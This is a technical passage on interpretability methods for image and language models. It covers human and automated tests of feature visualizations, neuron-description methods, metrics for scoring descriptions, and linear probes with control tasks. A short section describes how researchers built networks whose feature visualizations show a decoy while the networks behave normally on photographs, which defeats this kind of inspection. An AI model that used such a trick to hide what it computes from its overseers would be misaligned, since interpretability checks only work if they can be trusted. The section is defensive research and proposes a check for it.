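Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which it does matter. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Chance was again 50%.

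The team recruited 50 people for each of five conditions. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, and those who saw feature visualizations scored 67%. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and they all scored within a point of 67%. Seven points is a small gain for nine reference images. A simple rule that ignores the unit and keeps the main object visible scores 63%.

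Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores. The squares may have been too crude to isolate small details, and scores tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect. Still, scores for most units were close to chance or only just above it, so knowing what a unit's strongest inputs look like gives a reader little idea of which part of an image activates it.

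### Larger networks and harder questions

Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, because more features can have their own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this by running the forced-choice task on nine image models, which ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

The team collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units. About 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks, which excluded people who failed obvious trials, answered implausibly fast or took part more than once. With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% on every model, and no model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Participants scored lower with feature visualizations than with photographs on every model where the team tried both.

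Drawing the new photographs from less extreme activations, a small change to the task, affected accuracy much more than any difference between models did. The team tested this on two of the models, starting with the 99th percentile, where accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile. Some units that were easy to understand at the extremes were harder to understand at less extreme activations.

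This is a serious problem for giving people an accurate mental model of a unit, because most inputs are not extreme. But the references in the harder task still came from the ends of the range, so we can't tell from the experiment how much exemplars from the middle would have helped.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Participants can also do well on forced-choice tasks by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated trials from the nine-model study but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about what activates the unit, yet accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above the 50% expected by chance. Participants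 could still see the weakly activating references and reject whichever of the two answer choices resembled them.

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26. But if we divide each gain by the largest gain possible, the models are nearly tied, with ResNet-50 gaining 57.5% of the 40 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 gaining 56.9% of 46.4 points. With either correction, a difference of a few points between two models' raw scores means very little.

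Their own task has no second image to eliminate. Participants see a MACO visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the unit is active in each. They then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect it to be active. The score compares the heatmap's value at the click with its values everywhere else. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ is the share that lie below the heatmap's average, then

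$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a unit is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels lie below the average. A click on a pixel that is higher than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A click exactly at the average level scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance, but clicking at random would average 0.35 on this unit.

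The team applied the task to SAE features from six vision transformers and analysed the responses of 377 people, including some who described features in words instead of clicking. Features from a medium-sized network trained on labelled photographs scored 86 out of 100, while those from four newer general-purpose networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Features that were active in small areas tended to be easier to locate. Random clicks score lower on such features, so the scoring method can't easily explain this result.

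People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. The participants who wrote descriptions were most confident about features from a network called DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. A designer who asks readers whether a display makes sense to them may therefore get a misleading answer.

### Scoring units without people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. To avoid this expense, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replace the participant with a program that performs the same forced-choice task (*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024).

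The program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of references E. The set E⁺ holds the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the corresponding new photographs. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

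where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to human results on 5% of the units. In a made-up case, q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.45 and 0.5. The bracket is then 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.25. If α were 6, the probability would be about 0.82. A unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

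The scores agree well with the human ones, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. The team considers 0.82 the maximum for individual units, given the noise in the human data. To test the score on units that people hadn't been shown before, the team picked those with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and gave them to 236 participants. The participants did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

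The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Colin and colleagues found no relationship between capability and interpretability, but they tested only six models and could easily have missed a correlation of this size. Most of the difference between models came from a minority of units that were nearly impossible to interpret.

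The score is useful for finding those units, whose top exemplars are unlikely to help anyone. A high score is weaker evidence, because it means that a unit's strongest inputs look alike and differ from its weakest, which would also be true of the fur unit with its ten dogs. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored well above chance.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits the judgement into separate measures, such as how clear a unit's exemplars look and how polysemantic the unit seems. These measures often outperformed the human participants in the studies that checked them. But the measures are also computed from the exemplars, so they can't detect a poor choice of exemplars.

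### One dataset can hide half the pattern

Sampling the full range of activations doesn't help if the dataset is too narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this with BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A neuron's strongest exemplars from one dataset seemed to share a simple concept, but its strongest exemplars from another dataset suggested a different concept. The same happened with directions in BERT's activation space. The team attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation vectors and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English.

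A made-up layer with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number rises with cooking and the second with law, and the unit is the direction (0.7, 0.7). In a collection of recipes, the activation vectors run from (0, 0) to (10, 1). The strongest exemplar is about cooking and has an activation of 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 7.7. In a collection of court rulings, the vectors run from (0, 0) to (1, 10), and the strongest exemplar is about law, with the same activation of 7.7. Someone who had seen only the recipes would call this a cooking unit and expect it to be inactive on court rulings.

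As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing hypotheses on several datasets. A researcher forms an explanation on one dataset, then checks it against exemplars from another, preferably one with different subjects and a different style. For the fur unit, wildlife photographs with no pets would show that the "dogs" explanation is wrong.

### Visualizations that show a decoy

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a dataset in this way, but it can be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built networks whose feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handle normal images.

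A simple version of the trick needs a detector s(x) that is 0 on photographs and 1 on synthetic-looking images. The manipulated unit has the activation

$$a(x) = (1 - s(x))\,r(x) + s(x)\,d(x)$$

where r is the real response and d is a decoy. On every photograph, the activation is r(x), so the network behaves exactly as before. But feature visualization starts from noise, where s(x) is 1, and so it climbs towards an image that maximises the decoy. A unit that responds to weapons in photographs could have visualizations full of flowers.

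Someone has to build such a decoy on purpose, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary networks, which process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. A visualization can therefore activate a unit strongly through a path in the earlier layers that no photograph activates, in which case it is poor evidence of how the unit responds to photographs. They also proved that feature visualization is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

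To check whether a visualization activates a unit in the same way real photographs do, a researcher can record the activations in every layer for the visualization, for the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and for unrelated photographs. If the visualization's activations in the earlier layers are no closer to those of the strongly activating photographs than the unrelated photographs' are, the reader shouldn't rely on it. VITAL may do better on this check than older methods because it matches activations in earlier layers to those of real patches. But matching the distribution of values doesn't guarantee that they occur in the same combinations. It is safer to treat any visualization as a source of hypotheses. If it shows feathers, a researcher can test whether the unit is active on photographs with feathers but no birds.

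## Describing a unit in words and checking the description

When people see only exemplars, each has to work out the pattern alone, and two people may settle on different patterns. A description such as "fur" or "four-digit years" gives everybody the same answer, and people can search thousands of descriptions. Descriptions are also easier to test, because each one divides all possible inputs into those that fit it and those that don't, and researchers can compare that division with the unit's activations.

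The methods below describe the inputs that activate a unit. Describing what the unit does to the output takes different evidence.

### Matching units with labelled concepts

Network Dissection, the method that counted nameable channels before and after a rotation, takes its descriptions from a fixed list. It uses images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, textures and colours. For each image, a channel produces a small grid of activations. The program stretches this grid to the size of the image, marks the pixels where the activation is above a high threshold, and compares the marked pixels with the outlines of every concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

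$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,t) = \frac{|A_k \cap C_t|}{|A_k \cup C_t|}$$

A_k is the set of pixels across the whole dataset where unit k is active, and C_t is the set of pixels that people labelled with concept t. The unit gets the name of the concept whose C_t has the highest intersection over union (IoU) with A_k.

Suppose the fur unit is active on 10,000 pixels of a dataset whose labels include "dog", "cat" and "short coat" but not "fur".

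| Explanation | Pixels it covers | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0.222 |
| cat | 4,000 | 2,500 | 0.217 |
| dog OR cat | 16,000 | 6,500 | 0.333 |
| (dog OR cat) AND NOT short coat | 10,000 | 6,300 | 0.460 |

For "dog", the calculation is 4,000 / (10,000 + 12,000 − 4,000) ≈ 0.222. Network Dissection returns a single concept, so it would label this unit "dog". The last two rows use Mu and Andreas's 2020 extension, which joins concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. Even the best combination leaves out carpets and fur hats, because the list has no word for what they share with long-haired pets.

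*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model, instead of people, to outline the user's chosen concepts in the images. A search then looks for the combination of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. The search runs separately on five ranges of activation, from weak to strong.

On 512 units of a network that recognises places, the average IoU for the strongest range was low, at 0.079, as was the 0.070 for outlines drawn by people. On average, the chosen combination covered 21% of the strongly active pixels, and only 14% of the pixels it covered were strongly active. A reader who used such a formula to predict where a unit is strongly active would usually be wrong.

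This kind of search always returns a description, even when no concept matches. For weak activations that matched no concept, it tended to return "building" with the human outlines and "person" with the model's. The descriptions can also be wrong when the list of concepts is unsuitable. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed a bird classifier with general photographs that already had outlines, the best matches for strong activations included "pool table" and "car". One unit in the places network was labeled "trade name, brand name" because the list had no term for a shop window. Once they added the missing terms, the search used them and the IoU rose.

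They also asked 100 people to rate, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of an explanation's concepts matched the active regions, how many had the right level of detail and how many mattered for the network's task. For the places network, the new method averaged 3.53, 3.19 and 3.34, similar to the 3.53, 2.98 and 3.13 for human outlines. For the bird classifier, a rival method whose segmentation model could recognise only a fixed set of everyday objects scored higher than the new one on matching (3.83 against 3.32) but much lower on relevance (2.59 against 4.30). Its label was often "bird", which La Rosa and Gilpin note is hard for non-experts to penalise. The same weakness let "animal" pass as a description of the pets neuron.

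### Generating descriptions without a list

MILAN, a captioning method from 2022, uses a model trained to write phrases about the image regions that activate a unit. The likeliest phrase is often too general, since "animal" is a safe caption for almost any picture of a bird. MILAN therefore maximises pointwise mutual information, as Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024):

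$$\mathrm{PMI}(d, E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here p(d | E) is the probability of phrase d given the active regions E, and p(d) is its probability for image regions in general. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.30 for the active regions and 0.15 in general, while "feathers" has 0.05 and 0.001. Their scores are ln 2 ≈ 0.7 and ln 50 ≈ 3.9, so MILAN would select "feathers", even though "animal" is more likely for the active regions.

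For language models, the usual approach is to give exemplars to another language model and ask what they have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they ran 50,000 excerpts through the network and kept the 20 with the highest activations. They then gave GPT-4 the tokens of these excerpts, each with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation.

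A single attempt often misses the pattern, so Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated many candidates and kept the best. Their procedure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct runs as follows:

1. Collect the texts with the most positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative ones. Neurons in this network can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. One of them is positive on phrases like "east coast" and negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.
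2. Have a language model write candidate descriptions for each set, showing it a different selection of 10 to 20 exemplars each time.
3. Have another model predict the neuron's activations on new texts from each candidate, and keep the candidate with the best predictions.
4. Fine-tune a small model on the winning descriptions, so that it writes good ones directly.

Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can get very different scores. For one neuron in the last layer, the best description, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86 out of 1. Another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08. It sounds just as plausible, and someone who asked for only one description might have received it.

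The procedure costs about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all 458,752 neurons. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the published descriptions, but a fine-tuned explainer with only 8 billion parameters later scored higher.

All these methods describe a unit from a fixed set of exemplars, so they cannot test inputs that the dataset lacks. MAIA, an agent from 2024, can run such tests. It gives GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, tools for fetching a unit's exemplars, generating images from text prompts, editing images, describing images and logging results. To test the fur unit, such an agent could generate images of a hairless dog and a woollen carpet, record the activations, and use the results to plan its next test. Atkinson and Feucht report that, on artificial units with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly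 preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools.

### Several meanings, and testing before reporting

Most methods still give each neuron only one description, even if the neuron is polysemantic, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025).

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort a unit's exemplars before describing them. Their method, SIEVE, works on image classifiers and has three stages.

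In its selection stage, SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by their median. If the ratio is below a threshold (10 in the paper), the unit is not clearly selective and SIEVE does not describe it. Otherwise, SIEVE takes the 20 images with the highest activations and crops each to the region where the unit is most active.

In the hypothesis stage, the method groups similar crops into clusters. For each cluster, it picks matching phrases from a list using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. A unit can therefore receive several sets of descriptions, one for each cluster.

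The verification stage turns each phrase into a prompt for an image generator and measures how often the resulting images activate the unit above its top 1% threshold. For neuron 162 of one network, "curly dense coat" passed, with 98% of its images exceeding the threshold. A rival hypothesis about small round whiskers also came from images that strongly activated the unit, but only 26% of the images generated from it exceeded the threshold.

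Ji and colleagues report that SIEVE's final descriptions activated the unit 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. This comparison overstates SIEVE's advantage, because SIEVE discards hypotheses with below-average activation rates and averages over the rest. Without the verification stage, the figure is 73%, which is still an improvement but leaves out the units that selection rejected. Rejecting them is useful to a reader, since a wrong description does more harm than a missing one.

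### Simulating activations from a description

Bills and colleagues introduced the most widely used check for language models. It works by simulation:

1. Take excerpts that played no part in writing the description.
2. Give a language model, the simulator, the description and the excerpts, but not the activations.
3. For each token, read off how probable the simulator considers each activation from 0 to 10, and use the average weighted by these probabilities as the prediction.
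4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations c and the real ones a.

The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations over n tokens. A perfect prediction gives 1, and an unrelated one gives about 0.

Take a unit with the description "days of the week" and the following sentence:

| | See | you | Tuesday | at | noon |
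|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97 because one strong activation dominates the result, even though the description gave no hint that the unit would be active on "noon". Halving every prediction would also leave the correlation unchanged. A high score therefore means that a reader could predict the peaks, but not necessarily the weaker activations or the actual values.

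According to OpenAI's own summary, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly even on this test. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports that about 5,200, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores fell in later layers and fell sharply when the network under study was larger.

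The low scores are partly due to the explainer. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and OpenAI could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and revising the explanation. But much of the problem is probably that the neurons themselves are hard to explain. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easy to explain, adjusting each direction to fit its own description, and reached an average score of 0.718 in layer 10. Because these directions were chosen to be easy to describe, their scores are not evidence that the network uses them.

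Descriptions have improved since then. Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions of Llama neurons scored 0.61 on average, while descriptions written by people scored 0.55. I don't think this shows that machines now describe neurons better than people do.

The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, so its scores may favour descriptions in that style. The scoring also used 20 strongly activating excerpts for every 5 random ones. Feldhus and Kopf raise a more general worry that a high score can reflect the simulator's ability to detect patterns as well as the quality of the description.

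### Detecting active inputs

A simpler check uses yes-or-no answers. In the method called detection, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model is given a description of a unit and a mix of texts, and predicts whether the unit is active on each text. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether those words activate the unit.

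Two separate measurements show how well a description fits a unit. Recall is the share of active inputs that fit the description. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that are active. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also fits every other use of the word. The description "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses the cases with "won't".

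How good a description looks depends heavily on the mix of texts used to check it. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 100,000 texts, and its description fits 5,000 of the texts, including 900 on which the unit is active.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
| Description doesn't fit | 100 | 94,900 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

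Recall is 900/1,000 = 90%, and precision is 900/5,000 = 18%. A reader who expects the unit to be active whenever the description fits will be wrong in 82% of those cases.

If we test the same description on 50 active and 50 inactive texts, it fits about 45 of the active ones. It fits 4,100 of all 99,000 inactive texts, or about 4.1%, so we expect it to fit about 2 of the 50 inactive texts in the test, and the other 48 count as correct. Accuracy is (45 + 48)/100 = 93%, and the correlation between fitting the description and being active is about 0.86, compared with 0.39 over all 100,000 texts.

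The balanced test makes active texts fifty times as common as they really are, which hides most of the false alarms. Accuracy on the full set is no better a guide, because this description scores 95.8% and one that fits no text would score 99%.

In principle, weighting the results of a balanced test gives the true precision, but 50 inactive texts are too few for this. The estimate would be 31% if the description happened to fit one of them and 10% if it fit four. It is better to draw two samples. The first is 100 texts that activate the unit, and the share that fit the description estimates recall. The second is 100 texts that fit the description, chosen regardless of what the unit does on them, and the share that activate the unit estimates precision. In this example, about 90 texts in the first sample would fit the description, and about 18 in the second would activate the unit.

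### How the best-scoring descriptions did

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took both measurements for the descriptions from Bills and colleagues. They randomly sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of neurons in the network.

To measure precision, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on it. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the active words fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed bad or ambiguous ones.

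Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the phrases that fit a neuron's description did not activate it. Average recall was 0.50, so half of what activated a neuron did not fit its description. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56. The neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

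The original scores did not predict this. Across the 300 descriptions, their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a weak correlation is less surprising when all the scores are between 0.8 and 1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring method used the five excerpts that activated the neuron most and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description looks right unless a random excerpt contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues instead test the neuron on phrases that fit the description. Half of those phrases would contain "2001" and fail to activate the neuron, so precision would be 50%.

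The descriptions were still far better than chance, since a description paired with a random neuron scored an F1 of zero. But they were little help in choosing a group of neurons. A classifier trained on 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one trained on 16 random neurons.

### Generating inputs that should activate the unit

When suitable inputs are rare, researchers can make them. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method for language models in which a language model writes new texts that fit a description. The description's score is the unit's average activation on these texts minus its average on unrelated ones, measured in standard deviations. On artificial units with known answers, SASC recovered the right description 88% of the time. This fell to about 67% when the units were noisy or the collection of text was restricted.

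In MAIA's evaluation, a language model takes each of three competing descriptions of a unit and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for images that should not. Another copy of the model then gets all 42 prompts and, for each description, picks the seven that should activate the unit most and the seven that should activate it least. Because the prompts are pooled, each description is also tested on images suggested by the other two.

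Comparison images are essential for checking a label. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) checked labels for 64 neurons in a scene classifier, using images from the web instead of generated ones. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images found by searching for it activated the neuron, and 32 labels passed.

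The label "cars" for neuron 28 passed the initial test with 97.5%. In a follow-up test, however, the neuron's average activation was 1.66 on pictures of cars and 1.59 on pictures for other labels, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The neuron is active on almost any picture. Of the 32 confirmed labels, 29 passed this follow-up test. Six neurons received the same label, "snowy mountain", so a reader can't tell from the labels how those neurons differ.

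Generated inputs also miss some errors, because they all come from the description. If a unit responds to every cat and the description is "black cat", every generated picture will activate the unit, and the test won't show that tabbies do too. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour descriptions that are too narrow. The image generator can also be a poor match for the network. When Ji and colleagues applied SIEVE to a classifier of satellite images, the activation rate fell from 84% to 75%.

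### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct descriptions to test which of 18 scoring metrics detect obvious mistakes. They treated each description as a list of labels, one per input, that records whether the input fits the description.

The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes the description too broad. A good metric should give the damaged description a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. This requirement applied to units in image and language models, and also to simulated units that matched their descriptions perfectly.

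| Metric | Noticed a description that was too narrow | Noticed a description that was too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
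| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active input fits the description better than a randomly chosen inactive one. The forced-choice tasks with pairs of photographs measure something close to AUC, so they share its weakness with broad explanations. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Cosine similarity also passed, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

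Most failures happen because the unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 100,000 texts, and we broaden a perfect description of it to fit twice as many texts. Precision drops from 100% to 50% and F1 from 1 to 0.67. But the 1,000 false alarms are only 1% of the inactive texts, so accuracy on a balanced test drops from 100% to about 99.5%. This is a particular problem for SAE features, which are designed to be rarely active.

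Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose correct description is known, such as the final neurons of a classifier, which each stand for one class. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66. Most published scores for language models, including the 0.8 from Bills and colleagues and the 0.61 from Choi and colleagues, use this last metric.

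If a unit is active on 1% of texts, a uniform sample of 1,000 texts contains only about ten on which it is active, and someone has to pay for labelling all 1,000. Where that is too expensive, a reasonable substitute is to estimate recall and precision from separate samples and calculate F1 from the two.

### Wording a description

A description can pass these checks and still mislead through its wording. Huang and colleagues remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". They point out, for example, that readers disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

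A description should state the kind of input and range of activations it covers and, where it matters, their sign, for example "on English web text, strong positive activations only". For spelling patterns, such as the "ab" fragments, a list or a search pattern is more exact than a phrase.

A good description includes counterexamples, if they exist. These are inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit, or that activate the unit but don't fit the description. For example, readers told only "days of the week" may wrongly predict that a unit responds to every use of Thursday, while "days of the week, but inactive on some uses of Thursday" prevents that mistake. Near misses, such as a hairless dog for a unit that responds to fur, show readers where the unit stops responding.

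Readers need to see a description's score and how it was calculated, because they can't tell what a bare "93%" measures. Plain counts are easiest to use, such as "90 of 100 texts that activated the unit fit this description, but only 18 of 100 texts that fit it activated the unit".

"No clear description" should be an allowed answer, because explainers and concept searches produce a phrase for every unit, even those with no simple pattern. According to the figures for GPT-2 XL, most units have no simple pattern. A team can set a minimum F1 before looking at the results, and also require each description to do clearly better than one borrowed from another unit. For units that fall short, the display can leave the description blank and show exemplars from the whole range of activations.

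## Probing for a property named in advance

Unlike the methods above, which start with a unit and look for words that fit it, probing starts with a property that a person has named, such as "this sentence is in the past tense". The person then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the network's activation vectors. Probing suits questions people already have, and it doesn't require any single neuron to have a clear description, but each probe can only detect the property marked by its training labels.

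### Fitting a probe

A typical probing experiment goes like this:

1. Collect inputs and label each one for the property.
2. Run the network on them and save the activation vector at one layer and one position, such as the last token.
3. Fit a logistic regression to part of the data.
4. Measure its accuracy on inputs held back from the fitting, and then on inputs from a different source.
5. Repeat for other layers and compare the scores.

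For a yes-or-no property, the logistic regression gives the probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where x is the activation vector, w holds one weight per entry of x, and b is an offset. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the average loss small, where the loss is −log p for an input that has the property and −log(1 − p) for one that doesn't. The weights w are a direction, so a linear probe's reading is a unit like any other, except that a person has had it made to order.

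The toy network shows why the different source in step 4 matters, even though it is easy to skip. Suppose the property is "the second input number is positive" and every labelled input begins with 2. One probe has weights (0, 0, 2) and offset −3, and another has weights (−1, 0, 2) and offset −1.

| Input | Activation vector | Second number positive? | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
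| (2, 1) | (2, 0, 3) | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (8, −1) | (8, 0, 2) | No | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Neuron A is 2 on every labelled input, so the two probes agree on all of them, and no amount of held-out data from the same source would reveal a difference. The first probe is wrong on (8, −1) because it uses only neuron C, which also rises with the first number. The second probe subtracts that influence.

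Probing first appealed to researchers as a way to compare layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes throughout the image classifier ResNet-50 to predict the same classes as the network. The probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer probed.

The layers rearrange information about the picture until a linear classifier can use it. Later layers contain no more of this information than earlier ones, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output and can lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

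They also found that layers can help a probe even before the network is trained. On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good score on a trained network therefore needs to be compared with the score on an untrained copy.

### What a high score does not show

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so the probe itself may have learned the task, using vectors that only record which word is present.

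Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

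They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real task but not on the control task. The larger probe also often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which the linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up signs of plurals and signs of names separately and combined them itself. If so, its tags came partly from its own computation rather than ELMo's.

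Suppose two probes read part of speech from the same layer. The first scores 97% on real tags and 90% on random ones, and the second scores 94% and 60%. Their selectivities are 7 and 34, and we learn more about the network from the second. The first can attach almost any label to almost any word, so it might have reached 97% even if the layer stored nothing except the identity of each word. The second does far worse on random tags, so the layer must make the real tags much easier to read than arbitrary ones, probably because words with the same part of speech have similar vectors. The first probe's extra three points may come from its greater capacity to memorise, but it is still the better choice for someone who just needs a tagger.

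Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe there may simply have had easier access to word identity.

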